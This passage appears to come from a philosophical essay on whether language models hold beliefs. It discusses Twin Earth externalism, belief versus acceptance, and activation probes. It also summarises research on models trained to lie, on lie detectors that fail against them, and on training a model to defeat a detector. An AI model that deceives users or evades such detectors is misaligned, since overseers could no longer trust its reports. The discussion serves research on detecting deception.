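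A mismatch detector doesn't need to settle what "water" refers to, as long as the model's word and its internal state refer to the same thing. This can fail if a researcher interprets them by different rules. Suppose Twin Earth's model runs in Geneva and sincerely tells a user that her glass contains water. If the researcher interprets the sentence by the user's language and the internal state by the model's training history, then the model has said something about H₂O while believing something about XYZ. The researcher would find a mismatch even though the model didn't deceive the user.

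Current lie detectors have more basic problems. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four of them on models whose hidden beliefs appeared in their written reasoning and carried over to new tasks. According to an accompanying post of the same name, most earlier models trained to lie did not meet this standard. When 31 ordinary models were prompted to lie, all four detectors worked better on the more capable models. On the 13 models trained to lie, the three detectors based on activations or output probabilities did much worse. The fourth, a model that read the written reasoning, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the study had selected beliefs that were readable there. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what models believe. Developers could also train a model to defeat a detector, as *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*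 (2026) demonstrates with its own method.

### Behaviour across conversations

Friedman and Duede think that looking inside models is the wrong place to start. They object mainly that probes cannot distinguish believing something from merely accepting it. An engineer may believe that a bridge can carry 40 tonnes but plan as if it could carry only 30. What she accepts guides her decisions and fits with her other assumptions, so it could meet much the same conditions as a belief. Philosophers tell the two apart by changing the circumstances, because acceptance varies with what is at stake, whereas belief responds to evidence.

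Friedman and Duede therefore recommend observing what models do across many situations. For a language model, they say, the situation is a conversation, and researchers can vary it by changing the model's weights or standing instructions, the user's prompts, the tools available, or how much earlier text the model can see. In one study they cite, Geng and colleagues asked models whether governments should ban single-use plastics and had them choose between disposable and reusable cutlery. After the models debated or read about such questions, both their stated opinions and their choices often changed. Friedman and Duede note that researchers can report this result without deciding whether the models have beliefs.

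Herrmann and Levinstein draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same difficulty. They argue that a model's behaviour is too limited to reveal its beliefs. Economists can pay people for accurate forecasts, but a model can't receive payment. They recommend looking for beliefs in the model's activations instead, because researchers have complete access to those. The two approaches are compatible, since a researcher could raise the stakes in a conversation and check whether a truth direction changes along with the answer.

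Friedman and Duede agree with externalists that we can't identify a mental state by studying an internal part in isolation. But they see varying the context as a way to rule out rival explanations, whereas externalists hold that the environment helps determine what the state is about. Friedman and Duede also use "environment" to mean the conversation, not the lakes and rivers around the people who wrote the training text. They call a test of a hypothesis severe if a model would almost certainly fail it when the hypothesis is false. No conversation could severely test whether a model refers to H₂O rather than XYZ, because its twin, which refers to XYZ, would pass too.

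Tools complicate this slightly. If both models order ten litres of water, a supplier delivers H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. The models' behaviour is the same if we describe it as sending an order, but different if we describe it as obtaining H₂O or XYZ. Fodor would choose the first description, but a customer who needed a particular liquid would care about the second.
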